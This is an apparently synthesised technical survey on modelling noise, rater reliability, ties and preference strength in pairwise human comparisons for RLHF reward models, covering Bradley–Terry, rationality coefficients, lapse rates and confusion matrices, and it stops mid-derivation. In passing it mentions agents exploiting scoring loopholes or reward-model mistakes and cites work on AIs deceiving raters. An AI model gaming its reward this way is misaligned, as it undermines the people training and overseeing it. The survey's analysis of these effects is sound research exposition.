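# Modelling noise, confidence, ties and preference strength in pairwise human comparisons

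## What does a pairwise comparison record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a hand-written scoring rule. The judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011, and lists uses in simulated control, games, robotics and image generation. RLHF's best-known use is tuning chatbots such as ChatGPT.

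Comparisons became popular because the alternatives are hard to use. Hand-written scoring rules tend to have loopholes; the survey's example is game-playing programs that quit early to avoid losing points. Demonstrations need a person who can do the task well, and it is often much easier to pick the better of two attempts than to write a good one.

### What the rater sees, and what the reward model learns

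A rater (a person who compares outputs) sees a prompt, which is the user's request, and two outputs that answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One output is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the longer output. The training example consists of the prompt, the two outputs and a label showing which one the rater preferred. It does not show whether the rater cared about the right name, the caveat or the length.

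Some labelling interfaces also record how strong a preference is. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. It also describes an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which Anthropic used in early work. The developers still reduced the answers to a binary label before training.

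Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives each output a single score, its reward. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that produces one number. Because the model computes this number from the text, it can score outputs that no rater has seen.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Inferring scores from choices requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors in games. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the model's assumptions about raters.

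Suppose the two outputs have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and write $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$ for the reward gap. The rater perceives each reward with some random error, $r_1 + \varepsilon_1$ and $r_2 + \varepsilon_2$, and picks whichever looks larger. So output 1 wins whenever $\varepsilon_2 < \varepsilon_1 + \Delta$. Now let both errors be independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Fix $\varepsilon_1 = t$, take the chance that $\varepsilon_2$ falls below $t + \Delta$, and average over $t$:

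$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})\,\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})\,dt$$

The substitution $u = e^{-t}$ turns this into an easy integral:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the errors are Gaussian instead of Gumbel, the same argument gives Thurstone's model, whose curve has nearly the same shape.

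A reward gap of 0 gives a choice probability of 0.50. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The curve flattens quickly, with the first unit of reward adding 23 percentage points and the third adding only 7.

Two features of the formula matter a good deal for what follows. Only the gap counts, so rewards of 1 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 102, and the scores have no natural zero. The unit of reward comes from the size of the errors. If the errors double in spread, a gap of 2 produces only 73% correct choices, and from the choices alone one cannot distinguish noisier raters from outputs that are closer in value. (A rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the gap, puts that noise level into the formula explicitly.)

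It is also unclear where the errors come from. Sun and colleagues derive the model by assuming that each rater is perfectly consistent but that raters differ from one another. They note that the same formula also follows from assuming fixed scores and randomness in the act of comparing.

Training then means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the observed labels are as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, given prompt $x$, the loss is

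$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

At a gap of 0 the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it rises to 3.05 if the model scores the rejected item higher by 3. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so no finite gap is best for a pair with a single label. If the pair instead has a hundred labels, split 73 to 27, the total loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, or almost exactly 1.

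### How the scores train a policy

The policy is the language model under training. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Left to itself this process would find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it was before this stage:

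$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known exact solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

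where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. It follows that the odds of one output against another change by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, a reward gap of 1 makes the better output 2.7 times as likely, relative to the worse, as it was before. A gap of 3 makes it 20 times as likely.

So the sizes of the gaps do affect the policy. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best output. That seems correct for a system that generates several outputs and keeps the top-scoring one, but it does not hold for the penalised objective above or when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second case with a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. If the safe action is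 worth 0, and the risky one is worth 1 nine times in ten and −L otherwise, the risky one is better on average only if L is below 9. But a rater who ranks good above mediocre above catastrophic gives the same three answers whether L is 2 or 200.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Solve the equation above for the reward, and it becomes $\tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it drops out of the gap. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

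$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

and one can train the language model on the comparisons directly. (DPO papers usually write β for the penalty weight $\tau$. It is a different quantity from the rationality coefficient.) DPO removes a training stage and keeps the choice model, so whatever is missing from a binary label is missing here too.

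### What one label leaves out

A pairwise comparison records which output the rater chose but omits much about the judgment behind that choice. A careful rater and one who clicks at random can produce the same label. If the interface has no tie option, a rater who finds the outputs equally good still has to pick one. The label also doesn't show whether the winner was slightly better or far better, or whether the rater was sure or guessing. Researchers have extended the choice model to account for each of these factors, with coefficients for individual raters, ties as a third outcome, and losses for graded labels such as "much better".

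Several of these quantities are easy to confuse because they vary together in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose two outputs explaining how to renew a passport are identical except that one misspells "receive" as "recieve".

| Quantity | Meaning | In the spelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Preference strength | How much better the rater takes one output to be | Tiny; either would do the job |
| Confidence | How sure the rater is that the chosen output is the better one | Near certainty |
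| Choice frequency | How often the same rater would pick that output if the pair came back many times | Close to 100% |
| Agreement | What share of different raters pick the same output | Close to 100% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice frequency of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6, which is very large if the outputs differ only by one misspelt word. A serious difference can also produce a small gap, which is more worrying. If two outputs give different doses of a medicine, one of them dangerous, raters with no medical training may split nearly evenly, which implies a gap near zero.

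*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), a theoretical paper on random choice, treats the order of preference, its intensity and the ease of comparison as distinct relations. It then describes utilities that represent all three, with the difference between two utilities giving the intensity and the absolute size of that difference giving the ease. The Bradley–Terry model takes this for granted. The spelling pair is easy to compare, but the preference is weak, so no single difference in utility can represent it.

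Experimental evidence suggests that how easily people can compare two options depends on more than the difference in value. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that, for a given difference in value, two options are easier to compare the more alike they are, and easiest when one is at least as good in every respect. A phone plan at \$11 a month and \$3.45 per gigabyte is better for almost anybody than one at \$10.95 and \$4.45. Comparing the first plan with one at \$32 and \$1.60 requires estimating data use and doing some arithmetic. In their experiments, people contradicted their own earlier choices more often on problems with harder tradeoffs, with a difference of 15 percentage points between the hardest and the easiest. The subjects chose among goods, lotteries and delayed payments, but extrapolating to chatbot outputs is fairly safe, since choosing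 between a thorough answer and a short, clear one involves the same kind of tradeoff.

A choice frequency also doesn't show how much people agree. A 60% share for option A could mean that everybody picks A six times in ten, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do (Si, 2026, *Is Complexity the Problem?*). Si gives an example from an experiment on snacks, in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. These shares convert to Bradley–Terry gaps of 1.66 and 0.32, which add up to 1.98 and predict that KitKat should beat fruit snacks 88% of the time. The actual figure was 61%. A mixture of people with fixed tastes, 39% of whom put fruit snacks first, reproduces all three observed percentages, so the population may have had no common scale even though the pooled frequencies looked like noise around one.

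Telling these cases apart would require showing the same pair to the same person many times, which Si notes is rarely feasible even in economics experiments. Such repetition is even rarer in reward modelling. Sun and colleagues report that in public chatbot rankings, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each output appears in only one comparison, so $N$ outputs yield $N/2$ labels. Some projects collect a few labels per pair, but hardly anyone observes a choice frequency directly.

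Without repeated labels for each pair, the reward model has to generalise across similar pairs. If a dataset contains many pairs that differ mostly in spelling, and nearly all the labels favour the correctly spelled version, the model minimises its loss by giving a large reward for correct spelling. Like agreement among repeated labels, consistency across similar pairs reflects how predictable the choice is, and only indirectly how much the choice matters.

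### What benchmark accuracy measures

The usual tests of reward models would not catch this. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected output. The reward model scores each output separately, and accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen output scores higher. Random scoring gets 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues selected pairs with a verifiable reason for the preference, partly because raters disagree so much in older test sets that the highest accuracy there is between 60% and 70%. They give typos as an example of a reason clear enough that a good reward model should choose correctly every time.

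A win by 0.01 and a win by 10 count the same when a comparison records only the winner. Suppose the true reward gaps in three pairs are 0.2, 1 and 3. A model that assigns gaps of 3, 1 and 0.2 has perfect accuracy, just like a model that assigns the correct gaps. But training on its rewards would push a policy hardest on the first pair, where the true gap is smallest.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by requiring the reward model to pick the one correct output among four, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%, but most of the benchmark still measures only accuracy. The exception is a subset of 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these prompts, a reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the gap between correct and incorrect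 answers larger than the spread among the correct ones. This subset measures the sizes of gaps, but only in the special case where some of them should be small.

*ResponseRank* proposes a more general measure, the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation, across pairs, between the absolute gap in true reward and the absolute gap in the model's reward. In the example with three pairs, the first model gets 1 and the second gets −0.88. Computing the measure requires the true rewards, which are known in simulations but generally not in datasets of human comparisons, so Kaufmann and colleagues can offer only an approximation for real raters.

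## What is a rationality coefficient, and can it be learned?

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes the same amount of noise in every choice. A rationality coefficient, β, makes that amount adjustable by multiplying the reward gap:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

β is the inverse of the spread of the random errors behind the formula. With a gap of 1, a rater picks the better output 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. At β = 0, the rater picks each output half the time, whatever the gap. As β goes to infinity, the probability of picking the better output approaches 100%, however small the gap.

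The formula comes from statistical physics, so researchers also call β the inverse temperature and describe people who choose by the formula as Boltzmann-rational. β reflects whatever makes choices noisy, including a hard question or an awkward interface, so it isn't purely a personal trait, despite the word "rationality".

### Deriving the formula from a shortfall

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for noise to take this form. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person chooses among options $c$ with rewards $r(c)$, and on average ends up with a reward that is $\epsilon$ below the best one available:

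$$\sum_c p(c)\,r(c) = r_{\max} - \epsilon$$

Many sets of choice probabilities satisfy this condition. Jeon and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out, because any other would build in some further assumption about the person. Maximising $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$ under the condition, with β as the Lagrange multiplier, makes $\log p(c)$ equal to $\beta r(c)$ plus a constant. Hence

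$$p(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

With two options this is $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The average reward rises steadily with β, so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. β is infinite when the shortfall is zero, 0 when it equals the shortfall from random choice, and negative when people do worse than random.

For a single pair, the shortfall is the gap times the chance of picking the worse output, $\epsilon = \Delta/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$. With a gap of 2 and β = 1, the chance of a mistake is 12% and the shortfall is 0.24.

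The argument is weaker for pairwise comparisons than for choices among many options. With two options, the shortfall fixes the chance of a mistake, so maximising entropy adds nothing. The same shortfall also implies a different β for each gap. A shortfall of 0.24 means β = 1 when the gap is 2, but about 0.19 when the gap is 0.5. Getting a single β for a whole dataset requires fixing the average shortfall across all pairs and maximising the total entropy. That is a reasonable default for someone who knows only how much a rater loses on average, but it is not evidence that real mistakes follow the curve.

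### Why choices alone do not reveal β

The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap. A rater with β = 2 facing a gap of 1 picks the better output 88% of the time, and so does a rater with β = 1 facing a gap of 2. Doubling every reward in a dataset and halving β therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

More labels do not help. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows this with the Fisher information, which measures how tightly a label constrains the unknown quantities. For one comparison with choice probability $q$, the information about the gap and β together is

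$$q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2 & \beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of this matrix is zero, so there is always one direction in which the label carries no information. In that direction, the gap grows and β shrinks while their product stays the same.

Most developers set β to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit of reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ratios between reward gaps or which policy has the highest expected reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) therefore treats comparisons of this kind as enough to determine the optimal policy, provided that raters see everything relevant. The paper is mainly about what goes wrong when they don't.

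To learn β itself, one needs comparisons for which the rewards are already known. In a calibration task, the experimenter gives the rater a scoring rule, such as 3 points for a red tile and 1 for a blue one, and asks for comparisons under that rule, so β is the only unknown. If every pair has a gap of 1 and the rater gets 88 out of 100 right, the most likely β is $\log(88/12)$, or 2.0. With only 20 such pairs, the standard error is about 0.7, and a rater whose β is really 2 has an 8% chance of getting them all right, which would make the most likely β infinite.

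Dividing the fitted rewards by the estimated β then puts them back into the original units. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) does this with a separate β for each person, and its error bound shows that an error in β causes a proportional error in every reward gap. An estimate 10% too high makes all the gaps about 10% too small.

### What mistakes reveal about strength

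A rater who never makes mistakes would tell us little about preference strength. Suppose three outputs have rewards 0, 1 and 3. An error-free rater puts them in the right order, but would give the same answers if the rewards were 0, 1 and 1.01. A rater with β = 1 picks the second over the first 73% of the time and the third over the second 88% of the time. The log-odds of those choices are 1 and 2, so the second gap must be twice the first. We can work out this ratio without knowing β, because a different β would multiply both log-odds equally.

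*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the general result that noiseless comparisons reveal only an order, while comparisons with Boltzmann noise also reveal relative sizes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about error-free comparisons of outcomes. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar effect outside comparisons. In its simulations, a robot with a correct model of the person sometimes inferred an irrational person's reward better than a rational person's.

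Comparisons give the most information about the size of a gap when the rater is somewhat noisy. When β is known, Xing's formula gives this information as $\beta^2 q(1-q)$. For a given gap, it is highest when β times the gap is 2.4, where the rater is right 92% of the time. For a gap of 1, a rater with β = 10 provides little more information than one with β = 0.1, because the first almost never errs and the second errs almost half the time.

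All this depends on mistakes becoming rarer in a known way as the gap between the outputs grows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* warns that many other kinds of noise lack this property. For example, a rater who always recognises the better output but answers one question in ten at random is right 95% of the time on every pair, so the frequencies don't show how strong the preferences are. Estimating frequencies also requires repeated labels or many similar pairs, which is one reason some researchers prefer to measure strength directly.

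### Does fitting β improve the learned reward?

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested calibration in a simulated 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. A reward function gave each of four colours a value, and the researchers scaled these values so that the vector they formed always had length 1. This fixes the unit of reward and so gives β a definite meaning.

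Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who compared paths, demonstrated a path, or stopped a moving robot. They calibrated β using each person's answers to five queries under each of four known reward functions. The learner then received five answers about an unknown reward and computed a probability for each of 1,000 candidate rewards. The researchers compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true value. They scored each by regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that the robot missed by following the inferred reward.

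When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true β. A default that was too low barely increased regret. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the side of underestimating β.

A small example shows why the two errors differ. Suppose five pairs each have a true reward gap of 1, and the rater gets four right and one wrong. A false reward function agrees with all five answers but gives each pair a gap of 0.2. The learner compares how probable the five answers are under the true and false reward functions.

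| Assumed β | Which reward the answers favour |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | The true one, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | The true one, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 | The false one, by 32 to 1 |

At β = 5, a mistake on a pair with a gap of 1 should almost never happen, so a single one is enough to make the true reward look very unlikely. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A β that is too low leaves the learner unsure but still favouring the true reward.

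Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that, when the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. They leave out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim seems wrong for ordinary values of β. After a single comparison, for example, the most likely reward is the one that makes the gap between the two options as wide as possible, which need not be the true reward. The simulations are better evidence for the advice than this proof.

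The advice also depends on the measure. When Ghosal and colleagues scored the same simulations by how far the inferred tile values were from the true ones, underestimating β did make the results worse. Regret measures only how well the robot behaves, and a robot can behave well with inaccurate rewards. A language model trained with a penalty for drifting from its reference model responds to the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so a low β may be less safe there.

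Real people also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, attended mostly to the most intense moment, or overrated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not the third. When the simulated people had both of the first two biases, learning from their demonstrations gave a regret of 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases.

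In a small experiment with real people, seven users gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. Demonstrations were deliberately hard because the marker kept sliding six times a second unless the user steered it. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and it helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34). The interface showed how long each path spent on each colour, so users could almost calculate the right answer, which left little noise to model.

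This calibration seems hard to run for chatbots. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it requires getting a person to adopt a known reward, which is easy when the task involves coloured tiles. Nobody can tell a rater that a clear explanation is worth exactly 1.3 units more than a muddled one. Test questions with agreed answers would measure how often a rater is right, but they would not give β without known differences in reward between the answers.

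### One β for a neural reward model

The benefit in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations came from a fixed reward scale, which a neural reward model doesn't have. If a developer trains the model with β = 0.5 instead of 1, the network can produce reward gaps twice as wide, and the predicted choice probabilities, the order of outputs and the benchmark accuracy all stay the same. Sun and colleagues note that the utilities can absorb such noise constants.

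The wider gaps push the policy harder, but the developer could get the same effect by halving the penalty weight τ. In DPO, β and τ are multiplied together in the loss, so they are a single setting. Some developers remove this effect too. For example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, rescaled the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy on them.

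Training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so a global β may still have side effects. With β = 5, a pair whose gap has reached 1 has a loss of 0.007 and hardly affects the network any more. With β = 0.1, the loss at the same gap is 0.64, and training keeps widening the gap. A developer might find that one value trains better than another, as with a learning rate, but no single value can help the network tell a careful label from a careless one.

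### Lapses

Christiano and colleagues made a different change to the choice model, and rescaling the rewards cannot undo it. They assumed a lapse rate of 10%, that is, a 10% chance that the rater answers at random:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one option is far better. That seems plausible for their task, in which contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and typically answered within five seconds. Under the formula, no output can have more than a 95% chance of winning.

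The difference matters most when the reward model scores the rejected output much higher than the preferred one, which appears in the table as a large negative gap. The pull is the slope of the loss, which measures how hard the label pushes the gap upward.

| Gap in favour of the chosen output | Loss, Bradley–Terry | Loss, 10% lapse rate | Pull, Bradley–Terry | Pull, 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
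| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| −5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a gap of 5 in the wrong direction, the Bradley–Terry loss is 5.0 and its gradient is almost at its maximum size. Including the lapse rate lowers the loss to about 2.9 and caps it at 3.0, however large the gap. The gradient shrinks to about a ninth of its Bradley–Terry value because a random slip is now the more likely explanation for the label.

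Suppose raters make mistakes on 5% of obvious pairs. The Bradley–Terry model can match that rate only by giving those pairs a gap of 2.9, even if the true gaps are 5 or 10. Lowering β would not solve the problem, because a low β puts most of the extra mistakes on close pairs. A lapse rate sets a minimum error rate for every pair, so the model can still give obvious pairs large gaps.

The drawback is that the lapse rate also weakens valid corrections when the reward model is confidently wrong. If the model has learned to score long answers too highly, and a careful rater rejects a long answer because of a dangerous error in it, the lapse rate reduces the effect of that label as much as it would for a slip. Christiano and colleagues list the lapse rate among several changes that had helped in early experiments, but they assumed the 10% figure instead of estimating it. One could estimate the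 rate with enough obvious pairs, because lapses limit agreement even on those.

### When β varies with the comparison

Some comparisons are harder than others even when the gaps in value are equal. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the outputs are close in value from pairs that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. For example, a fluent answer with a subtle factual error may be much worse than its rival, yet hurried raters may split almost evenly. Xing models this by giving each comparison its own β, which is lower when the relevant difference takes more effort to find.

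Fitting a single scale to such data can rank outputs in the wrong order. In an example adapted from Xing, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.4 when raters compare A with B, 0.2 for A with C, and 2 for B with C. Then A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the majority is right on every pair. But if each pair gets 100 labels, A wins 120 comparisons in total and B wins 128. When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by total wins, so it wrongly puts B first, and collecting more labels would only make this result more certain.

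Xing looked for traces of such distortion in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. If one scale fits the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models should add up to zero. Violations of this rule made up 4.2% of the variation, against an expected 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). A single scale therefore fits closely but not exactly, with a misfit of about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for sampling noise. Xing points out that pooling different prompts and raters can produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that limited attention was the cause.

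If β can vary freely from pair to pair, the choices give no information about the sizes of the reward gaps. Any set of rewards that agrees with the majority on every pair will fit the data perfectly if each pair's β is set to its observed log-odds divided by its reward gap, as Xing shows. Evidence about β must therefore come from a source other than the choices.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get it from a language model that acts as a judge. The judge sees the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The β for that comparison is then

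$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply β drops around it. With the values for their larger dataset, $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$, a $D$ of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a $D$ of 0.5 gives 0.05. In effect, β is almost a switch.

Putting a low β inside the loss differs slightly from giving the label a low weight. If raters choose one side of many similar pairs 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1 when β is 1. It becomes 2 when β is 0.5, because a lower β assumes noisier raters, who would agree that often only if the gap were larger. Halving the weight of every label while keeping β at 1 would leave the best-fitting gap at 1.

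Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy. One set has 205 questions and the other about 29,000. They paired each correct answer with a biased one and, without using human labellers, marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained reward models on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model on each reward model's scores.

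On the larger set, the language model trained with the varying β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. Models trained with random values of β, or fixed values from 0.1 to 1, were correct about 1.7% of the time. The fixed values all gave nearly the same result, as one would expect if the network absorbs a global β. The advantage of the varying β remained when the mix of labels changed. It raised accuracy from 47.9% to 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, and from 1.8% to 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one.

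The judge has to consider the rater's choice as well as the question. On the smaller set, basing β on both the scenario and the response gave 50% correct answers, and basing it on the response alone gave 55%. Basing it only on whether the scenario tends to provoke bias gave 9%, no better than a fixed β. Lowering β for every answer to a tricky question gives less weight to the raters who avoided the bias as well as to those who showed it.

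These gains probably owe more to the judge than to the labels. If three biased labels each get a β of 0.05 and one correct label gets 0.95, the correct label starts out with about six times their combined influence, so the judge has effectively decided which answer wins. The results for separate biases fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point for the four where the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone, which would show how much the raters' labels added. They also acknowledge a risk of paternalism. Their questions have correct answers, but in ordinary chatbot comparisons a judge could mistake an unusual but sincere preference for a bias and give it almost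 no weight.

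## How is each rater's reliability estimated?

A single β for a whole dataset can't be separated from the scale of the rewards, but the ratio of one rater's β to another's can be estimated, because the model gives all raters the same rewards. If one rater picks the better of two outputs 88% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time, the log-odds of their choices are about 2 and 0.5. The first rater's β is then about four times the second's, whatever the unit of reward.

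Such differences can overturn a majority vote. Suppose the reward gap in a pair is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. One rater with β = 2 votes for the first output, and three raters with β = 0.5 vote for the second. The rater with β = 2 would vote this way 88% of the time if the gap were +1 and 12% of the time if it were −1, so the vote multiplies the odds in favour of the first output by 7.4, which is $e^2$. Each opposing vote divides the odds by 1.65, which is $e^{0.5}$. The log-odds are

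$$2 - 3 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

so the first output is better with probability 0.62, despite losing the vote by three to one. If we gave all four raters their average β of 0.875, the log-odds would be −1.75 and the probability only 0.15.

Researchers usually have to estimate these βs from the same labels they use to learn the rewards. Some give each rater a separate β. Others record each rater's typical mistakes, separate careful raters from spammers, or predict β from facts about the rater.

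### A separate β for each rater

With a β for each rater $j$, the choice model becomes

$$P_j(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\beta_j \Delta)$$

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the rewards and the βs together. Their algorithm holds the rewards fixed while it updates every β, then holds the βs fixed while it updates the rewards, and repeats this until the predictions stop improving. The update for a rater's β is

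$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the current reward gap in favour of the output that the rater chose in comparison $i$, so it is negative if the rater chose the lower-scoring output. The number $\kappa_i$ equals $\tanh(\eta_i/2)/(2\eta_i)$, where $\eta_i$ is $d_i$ times the previous β. It comes from a technique that replaces the logistic problem with a series of quadratic ones, which are easier to solve.

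Suppose a rater labels ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and agrees with the current rewards on eight of them. The numerator is 8 − 2 = 6. If β starts at 0.8, $\kappa$ is 0.237 and the update raises β to 1.26. The next update raises it to 1.36, and further updates converge to $\log(8/2) \approx 1.39$, the β of a rater who gets eight out of ten such pairs right.

When the algorithm re-estimates the rewards, it gives more weight to the choices of raters with a high β. A neural reward model with $\beta_j$ inside the loss would do the same. At a reward gap of 0, the gradient from a label by a rater with β = 2 is four times as large as from one by a rater with β = 0.5.

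Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the choices, so Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards to a standard spread after each round. They also allow negative βs, for raters who tend to pick the worse output. Reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the choices alone are not enough to tell a mostly honest crowd from a mostly dishonest one. They start every rater at 0.8, which assumes that most raters are trying to answer correctly.

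On real labels, the extra βs helped only a little. In one dataset, 4,091 raters made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. The Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% of face pairs correctly, and the model with a β for each rater ordered 79.21% correctly. The gain was larger, from 68.04% to 69.59%, in a dataset of 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. The face data probably left little room for improvement, because its creators had already removed raters who failed test questions with large age gaps.

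The large gains came from simulated raters. Shejole and colleagues supplemented the face data with raters who clicked at random, always favoured one side or deliberately gave wrong answers. As the share of these raters rose to 44%, the Bradley–Terry ranking got much worse, while the model with separate βs held up well. That model also did much better than Bradley–Terry on fully simulated data with βs drawn evenly between −1 and 1, so about half the raters tended to pick the worse output. But when the simulated βs were between 0 and 1 and labels were scarce, Bradley–Terry did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

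### Confusion matrices and expectation–maximization

A confusion matrix can describe a rater who tends to click on the left-hand output, which a β cannot. The matrix has a row for each true answer and a column for each possible label, and each entry is the probability that the rater gives that label when that answer is true. Statisticians have used such matrices since the 1970s to combine judgments from several observers.

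The true answers are unknown, so the usual way to fit the matrices is expectation–maximization, which alternates between guessing the answers and re-estimating the raters. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons of chatbot outputs. If $\pi_t$ is the share of pairs with true answer $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the answer is $t$, then the expectation step gives each pair $i$ the probabilities

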